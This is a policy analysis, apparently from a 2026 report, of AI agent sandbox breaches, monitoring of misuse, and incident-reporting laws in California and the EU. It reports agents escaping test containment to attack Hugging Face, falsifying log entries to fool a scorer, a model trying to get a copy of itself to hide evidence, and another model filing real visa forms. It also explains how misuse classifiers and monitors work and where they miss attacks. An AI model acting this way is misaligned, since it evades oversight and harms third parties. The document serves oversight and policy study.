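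Reviews of old logs found the three Anthropic incidents and, apparently, the May activity at OpenAI. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted the Anthropic review, and the Hugging Face breach prompted the OpenAI review. The long gap in the Medicare case suggests that a later review found that breach too, but the evidence is inconclusive.

This pattern is a good reason to disclose breaches. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible, OpenAI made its own disclosure five days later, and within another three days Anthropic had found breaches that had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might have kept running its faulty tests.

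It also means the table is not a reliable count. A developer with no known breaches may have contained its agents well or may never have searched its logs. The number of incidents at a company is hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many runs it checked, as Anthropic did.

Developers also varied in how quickly they told victims. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, and Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organisations. In the Medicare case, the developer notified the government at least ten days after discovering the breach, and possibly as many as forty. Until it is notified, a victim that has not discovered the breach itself cannot change its passwords or look for further damage.

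### Danger before public release

In January 2025, eighteen months before the Hugging Face breach, METR argued that a powerful AI model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company, because someone may steal it, staff may misuse it, or it may pursue goals its developer did not intend. Testing a product shortly before release makes sense when the main danger is to customers, but it comes too late to prevent these harms. METR therefore wanted developers to assess models during development and before extensive internal use, and to be more open about what they had built. It conceded that testing before release still prevents many harms, such as misuse by the public.

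The breaches are strong evidence for the part of this argument about unintended goals. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so it would never have faced a release evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol had faced one, and OpenAI published the model's system card two days before Sol agents joined the attack under test conditions with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI stresses that those conditions differed from ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software around its coding product could reduce a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it examined. OpenAI already understood this failure when it ran these tests, so the results may overstate how well the same protections would handle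 a new one.

Even if the results hold, they partly support METR's case. They suggest that the customers' version was much safer than the internal one, and that the internal one therefore needed the closest supervision. OpenAI supervised the internal version least, because it had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere.

Running the tests with every safeguard on would make them safer, but it would hide what the model could do for a thief or for an attacker who had found a way around the safeguards. A strong release evaluation needs that information, especially for irreversible dangers. It is probably better to keep the dangerous tests and treat the test environment itself as a hazard, with containment and monitoring at least as strict as those used for customers.

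A check during training might have revealed the problem earliest. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that the main model's agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run. Training sometimes rewarded them for this, because a forbidden route could lead to a correct answer. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant in one run, but the rate of more serious ones rose sharply. A monitor that counted such messages without grading their severity would have missed the change.

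### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped all use and training of the main model by 25 July and locked away its weights. It later paused some other training for two weeks, while Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). These pauses gave staff time to repair the test environments and limited the number of agents running meanwhile. Anthropic was resuming its tests by early September. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also introduced rules for outside testing companies, moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR.

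In July, OpenAI's containment had a common-cause failure, in which a weakness in one package service let all the agents both communicate with each other and reach the internet. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk tests, so agents that get through one still face the other. This helps only if the layers do not depend on another shared service.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring to training runs and evaluations, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. Two other plans may matter more, because people hesitated in June. OpenAI is specifying who has the authority to stop an activity, and it is building a system to end an evaluation automatically if the people it alerts do not respond quickly. An automatic stop will sometimes ruin a legitimate experiment, but that seems a minor loss for a test that has already lost containment once.

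These measures leave the developer to judge its own conduct. METR has called for independent investigators to examine serious incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Investigators brought in after an incident also depend on the developer to choose the dates and supply the records, as METR's did in August.

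Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company on an ongoing basis, could avoid some of these problems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have questioned the decision to continue, but only with access to security alerts and a direct route to someone who could overrule the on-call staff. Both commitments are voluntary, and evaluators may hesitate to challenge a company that can remove them at will.

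OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Developers usually make one before deployment, but under this proposal they would need one before a frontier training run could continue. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training its highly persistent model on 11 June, about two weeks after staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. If continuing that run had required a safety case, OpenAI would have had to explain the earlier event and show that the new model could not do the same.

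The proposal would work only if the people judging the argument look for evidence against it. Before the July attack, OpenAI could have written a persuasive case because its sandbox had no direct internet access and staff had repaired the known weakness. Both statements were true on 7 July, when the tests resumed, but agents were online the next day.

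## Monitoring for misuse: the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In misuse, the model does what a malicious user asks, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which did something nobody had asked them to do. A release evaluation can measure how much help a model would give an attacker, but the harm depends on who uses the model and for what, which the developer learns only after release.

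Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders often want the same help. Specialists hired to break into a company's network so that it can fix the weaknesses need a model with much the same skills as a spy would want. In its description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A developer whose tests reveal such skills can block this work for everyone, allow it for everyone or try to tell users apart, which requires monitoring.

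### How Anthropic found the campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

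Investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

Anthropic already knew that its models had such skills. It had recently argued that AI had become useful for both attack and defence, based, it says, on evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. Those evaluations could not show that this group would open accounts and lie about its purpose.

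The lie worked for a while because the individual tasks looked legitimate. Anthropic says the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. This suggests that a pattern across many requests revealed the group, although the company does not name the safeguard that detected it.

Anthropic also does not say when the campaign began or how many intrusions came before mid-September, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay or the harm that the bans prevented. Some accounts may have stayed active for days after the first alarm, which matters because such attacks can move quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case in which criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

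After the investigation, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and started prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It has not published figures on how much these changes helped. By September 2026, it reported that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### What outside experts disputed

Much of the public argument was about how autonomously Claude had acted. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) reports that outside researchers doubted the estimate. Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and a share of actions is weak evidence of who made the important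 decisions. The company also concedes that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, so the operators had to check its results.

Other critics distrusted the whole account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some security researchers and AI practitioners called it "made up" or exaggerated. The same article, as reposted by Digitpatrox, quotes a complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own systems). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people seeking "regulatory capture" were behind the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

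LeCun's objection concerns Anthropic's motives and does not show that any particular claim is false. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because without them nobody else could easily check the story. Within a day of publication, SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with independent analysis and statements from victims or government agencies.

How well monitoring performed depends little on whether Claude did 90% of the work or 50%. Figures such as the ten days and the 30 targets do bear on it, but they also come only from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. The company's 2026 report is easier to check because it lists indicators of compromise and, for one suspected Russian group, cites a Microsoft report on the same method of theft. This makes Anthropic's threat reports more credible in general, but does not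 confirm the company's account of the 2025 campaign.

### From fast classifiers to human investigators

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so one of them can check every request. Anthropic's classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best documented example of such checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that works while the model is still writing its reply.

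A probe, which is a very small classifier, analyzes the model's internal activity. It adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier evaluates the request together with the reply so far. The system then combines both scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. An earlier version evaluated requests and replies separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own.

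Some checks are too slow to run while the user waits. One example is OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that analyzes possible violations step by step. According to *Exstill* (2026), which collects what several developers have published about their monitoring, OpenAI uses faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines and sometimes sends the reply before the analysis is finished. The analysis then comes too late to stop that reply, but it can still lead to action against the account.

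The next layer, account-level analysis, combines signals from many sessions, and sometimes from several accounts that seem to belong together. Human investigators then decide what the pattern means. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified as breaking its rules on cyber activity. The bans show that these layers find real cases, but nobody can calculate the miss rate without knowing how many similar accounts they missed.

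### Why an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms

Serious misuse is rare, and this makes even an accurate monitor difficult to use. Suppose that a service handles 1 million conversations, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags

0.9 × 10 = 9 harmful conversations and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones.

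Fewer than 1 in 100 flags points to actual misuse. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the team spends about 168 hours finding nine cases.

Now suppose a slower classifier, with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, examines the flagged conversations before people do. It passes on about 8 of the 9 real cases and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, and people can review these roughly 18 conversations in three hours. But the combined system misses 19% of the harmful conversations instead of 10%.

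The developer could instead run both checks on all the conversations and act whenever either one raises a flag. The table compares these choices.

| Rule | Harmful conversations caught, out of 10 | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both checks must flag | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Either check may flag | 9.9 | 10,990 | 0.09% |

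It makes sense to require both flags before banning a customer, but to act on either one alone when a single miss could be catastrophic and blocking a harmless request does little damage.

The table assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same cases, acting on either flag catches fewer than 9.9 cases. If the same harmless chemistry question triggers both, requiring two flags removes fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute.

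### What the published figures show

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-stage system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At those rates, out of a million queries, the larger classifier would check 55,000 and the system would flag 500 for refusal. If 10 of the million queries were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 490 refusals would be mistakes.

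That is a large improvement on the first version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic now estimates the added compute at roughly 1%. Monitoring agents' work can take more. OpenAI checks all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra's outside customers for misaligned behaviour, and says this takes significant compute.

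The average false-alarm rate can be low even when a few users face many false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in tests, the first version of the classifiers raised false alarms on 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of expert-level ones. The chemists with the most use for a capable model were therefore the most likely to be refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

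Cunningham and colleagues do not give a miss rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows which harmful requests the system let through. Instead, they paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The new system is probably stronger, but this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence. The attempts were also not independent, because the attackers learned from one to the next.

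Developers can run this kind of attack as a test before release. A good release evaluation for misuse covers both the model's skills and the monitors that will guard it.

When a release evaluation finds dangerous skills and the classifiers are not yet precise, a developer can block most queries on the subject, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. In August a more precise classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, though professional virology, toxicology and drug development stayed blocked.

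The cyber safeguards had a similar drawback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 diverted queries in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found in early testing that Fable 5 diverted his routine defensive work, according to a CSO article reposted on longform.social. The two findings can both be accurate, since most users never ask about security.

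Fixing a gap in a safeguard can also create new false alarms. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. The successor, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

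The strict approach may have worked. Among the cyber cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or the related Mythos models, and all the attackers had used models with weaker safeguards. This gives some support for acting strongly before release, but the same result would be expected if attackers preferred models that were easier to misuse, or if monitoring missed the more careful attackers.

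### Patterns across sessions and the need for logs

GTG-1002's tasks looked legitimate individually, so a better classifier for single exchanges might not have caught the group. Account-level analysis can work with much weaker evidence. Suppose a faint warning sign appears in 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 10% of an attacker's. One sign means little, but over 200 requests the ordinary user averages 2 and the attacker 20. If the developer investigates every account with at least 10 signs, it will catch more than 99% of such attackers and investigate about 1 in 25,000 ordinary users.

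The calculation treats warning signs as random, but professional network testers produce them routinely. An account-level monitor will therefore flag many testers, and an investigator then has to find out who the customer is and whether the network's owner agreed to the work.

A stolen account creates the opposite problem, because someone else is using a genuine customer's access. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals used a victim's stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A sudden change in how a customer uses the model may be the best sign of theft, but a monitor can detect it only with a record of earlier use.

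Many business customers do not want the developer to keep that record. Under zero data retention, the developer deletes prompts and replies after processing each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety systems for such customers assess each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may appear only across several of them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and approved reviewers can read them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag.

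Whereas Anthropic required data logs, OpenAI previewed a zero-retention system in August 2026. The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Anthropic has since moved towards a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers store the logs, Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of them, and the customers' staff review what it flags. Some regulated customers, such as banks and law firms, had good reason to ask for this because they face strict rules on who may see confidential material.

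The system opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, writes that customers report back on flagged transcripts, while Anthropic receives information about the monitoring but cannot read the conversations. This should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to find them. If the customer is the attacker, its reviewer has an incentive to call a flag a false alarm. Anthropic can limit that risk by choosing carefully which organisations may join. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any retention until the system was ready, so during that period nobody could search their older traffic for patterns.

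### When no one can monitor use

Even a developer that keeps every log sees only the activity on its own service. Anthropic acknowledged in its GTG-1002 report that it could not see what the group might have done with other companies' models. If the attacker in the example above spread the 200 requests evenly over five providers, each would see about 4 warning signs, well below the threshold of 10. Providers can share what they find, and Anthropic says it passes intelligence to industry partners, but providers usually share information after one of them has noticed something.

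When a model's weights are openly released, users can run it without the provider. The provider then has no account to ban, and users can switch off any classifier that came with the model. Anyone who can retrain the model may also be able to remove its tendency to refuse. Running a model independently also helps defenders, as it did when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack.

The release evaluation may then be the developer's last check, and it should measure what the model can do without its safeguards and compare that with what people can already get. Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' findings and confirmed that several less capable models could identify the same software weaknesses. These included Kimi K2.7, from a family of models whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes. Blocking that particular help in Fable 5 therefore did little to keep it from attackers.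 If a new open model adds equally little to what is available, the lack of monitoring also adds little risk.

For a model that would add a great deal, a developer can offer a hosted version first and monitor its use for some months before deciding whether to release the weights. This lets the developer use evidence from later safeguards in the decision, though patient attackers may wait for an unmonitored version. If the evaluation leaves real doubt about catastrophic misuse, the developer should keep the weights private.

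## Incident reporting laws in California and the European Union

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided themselves what to tell the public about their failures, and when. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), this is usual after AI breakouts, and governments are demanding change. A legal reporting duty requires companies to give the information to an outside body by a deadline. It can also bring together reports from companies that do not share them with each other. Suppose ten developers each have a certain kind of failure once every five years on average. Each would see one odd event, but an authority that heard from all ten would receive about two reports a year and might recognise a pattern.

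The deadline for reporting an incident normally runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a reporting duty does not by itself help developers detect incidents. Anthropic found its models' breaches on 24 July 2026, about three months after the first one, and published its findings on 30 July. A 15-day limit would have expired on 8 August, so it would not have shortened the delay. A duty may even discourage developers from searching their logs, because they only have to report incidents they discover.

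### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
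2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model evading the control of its developer or user, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

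The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On a literal reading, the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. An escaped model that threatens to injure people but has not yet done so would not trigger it unless the escape met the second or fourth definition of such an incident.

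The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and it must indicate whether the incident involved internal use. The statute does not require a cause, logs or the number of times the model ran, so the office could not calculate a failure rate from the required contents.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. If a large developer fails to report an incident, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them.

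Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and from 1 January 2027 it must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. The public can also submit reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It gives no count on that page of the reports it has received, and it has not yet published the first annual summary.

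### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach clearly did not meet the threshold for three of the four kinds of incident.

The first kind requires death or bodily injury, so it excludes the breach regardless of what the agents copied. The third kind partly fits, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, but it also requires injury, and nobody was injured.

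The incident partly fits the second kind. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which is the sort of conduct the law associates with catastrophe. But the known harm was far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The statute counts damage to intangible property, which could include stolen code, but not a fall in a company's share value.

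Only the fourth kind requires no harm, and whether the incident qualifies is less obvious. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in this fourth definition, and it covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly and reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking of the test's own targets. The agents falsified some log entries, so a lawyer could argue that they used deceptive techniques outside the exclusion.

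That argument would still have two problems. The law requires deception aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, but METR thought the false entries were probably meant to fool the automated scorer. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute contains no test for that. Snow's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but another official could have reached a different one.

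The fourth definition would matter more for incidents in ordinary internal use. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, and the exclusion for evaluations would not obviously apply. Whether OpenAI had to report these attempts again depends on how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe, which the developer judges first. Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how OpenAI decided.

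Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the text fairly but fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The breach produced a lot of that evidence, but the state had no right to a report on it.

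### OpenAI's request and the state's reply

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

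The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. Some near misses would too, because the conduct only has to be capable of causing the harm. But the harm must be to a third party, so the definition would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own servers, as some did in July, or a model that deleted an employee's work. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections against models that circumvent internal controls.

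The proposed monitoring duty may be more useful than the lower reporting threshold, which would accomplish little at a company that was not running its monitors. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and manage the risks of internal use, and to follow what they publish, but it does not set a minimum level of monitoring.

Constantin describes the request as a reversal because OpenAI had once opposed the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* instead calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention SB 53. In that letter, OpenAI asked for state rules that matched federal and international ones and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation.

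The legislature had little time to respond because its session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks.

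On 18 November, California announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers were due back on 7 December, so these were still proposals at the end of November.

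Of the two changes to reporting, the wider definition matters more. OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within 48 hours. But there had been earlier warnings. Around 26 May, OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If the law had covered such escapes, OpenAI would have had to report this one by about 10 June under the current deadline, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. An official might not have acted on the report, but someone outside the company could at least have asked why the tests were continuing.

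California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI in the week of the recommendations, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The suit can lead to penalties without settling whether developers should have to report future attacks.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report incidents. These systems include software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider therefore cannot lawfully avoid discovering incidents by failing to look, as it could under a reporting duty alone.

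Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

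The EU's threshold in Article 73 is much lower than California's, since one death or one serious breach of fundamental rights is enough. But harm must still have occurred, so Article 73 would not cover an agent that escaped from its sandbox and was caught before it caused harm.

The article also requires the provider to investigate after it reports an incident. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes without first telling the authorities. This could conflict with a quick rollback, but the provider can resolve that by notifying the authority first and keeping a copy of the faulty version, which takes little time if it has prepared.

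Most of this has not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the act from the main high-risk requirements, but they apply only to systems the act classes as high-risk, so in practice they should start when that classification does.

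### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

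The act leaves "undue delay" undefined. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, supplies deadlines:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

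A first report can be incomplete. The provider must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Under the code, reports should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which is far more detail than California's short statement. They should also include patterns in the provider's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore receive data on near misses through these reports, but only after a serious incident.

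The Hugging Face breach fits the 5-day category almost exactly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. OpenAI therefore gave notice in Europe of an event that fell below the reporting threshold in its home state, California, although it might have done so without being required to.

GovAI also notes that the European regime does not require an independent external investigation. METR needed OpenAI's consent to examine the breach. An authority that receives a developer's root cause analysis has to trust it or find the means to check it.

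The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A provider covered by Article 55 of the AI Act must still report serious incidents if it doesn't sign, but it has to show in some other way that its reports were prompt.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds little to California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's four kinds of incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours. On Snow's reading of the shared definition, New York would not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach either.

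| Rules | Main trigger | Deadline | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Postponed with the high-risk rules |
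| EU, Code of Practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Applies to signatories |

At the federal level, the demand for incident reporting is broader but has less legal backing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed.

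The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training. If a federal standard emerges, SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with it in place of its own reporting rules, provided the standard is at least substantially equivalent. That condition is easy to meet while California's threshold is so high.

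### Near misses and the volume of reports

The visa applications would not be reportable under SB 53, and it is hard to call them serious harm. They are still useful evidence, because a model that moves from a broken practice site to a real one might do the same with a payment system. A duty to report only harm that has already happened leaves out this kind of evidence. Such a duty is clearer, though, because a developer and an official can usually agree that someone has died but may argue for weeks about what an agent could have done.

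An earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, took a broader approach, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That seems likely, though "demonstrably increased" could be disputed in the same ways as SB 53's fourth definition.

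The main objection to broad reporting duties is that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. Suppose a developer's agents run 1 million sessions a day and try to cross some boundary in 1 out of 10,000. If each attempt must be reported and an official needs half an hour per report, that developer's 100 daily reports would take 50 hours to review. Most would concern an agent that tried a blocked web address and gave up. An important report could easily go unread even though the developer had met its legal duty.

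Aviation has a similar problem, and NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other hazards from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Analysts first screen the reports for urgent dangers, then study only some in depth. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, so pilots have a reason to report honest mistakes.

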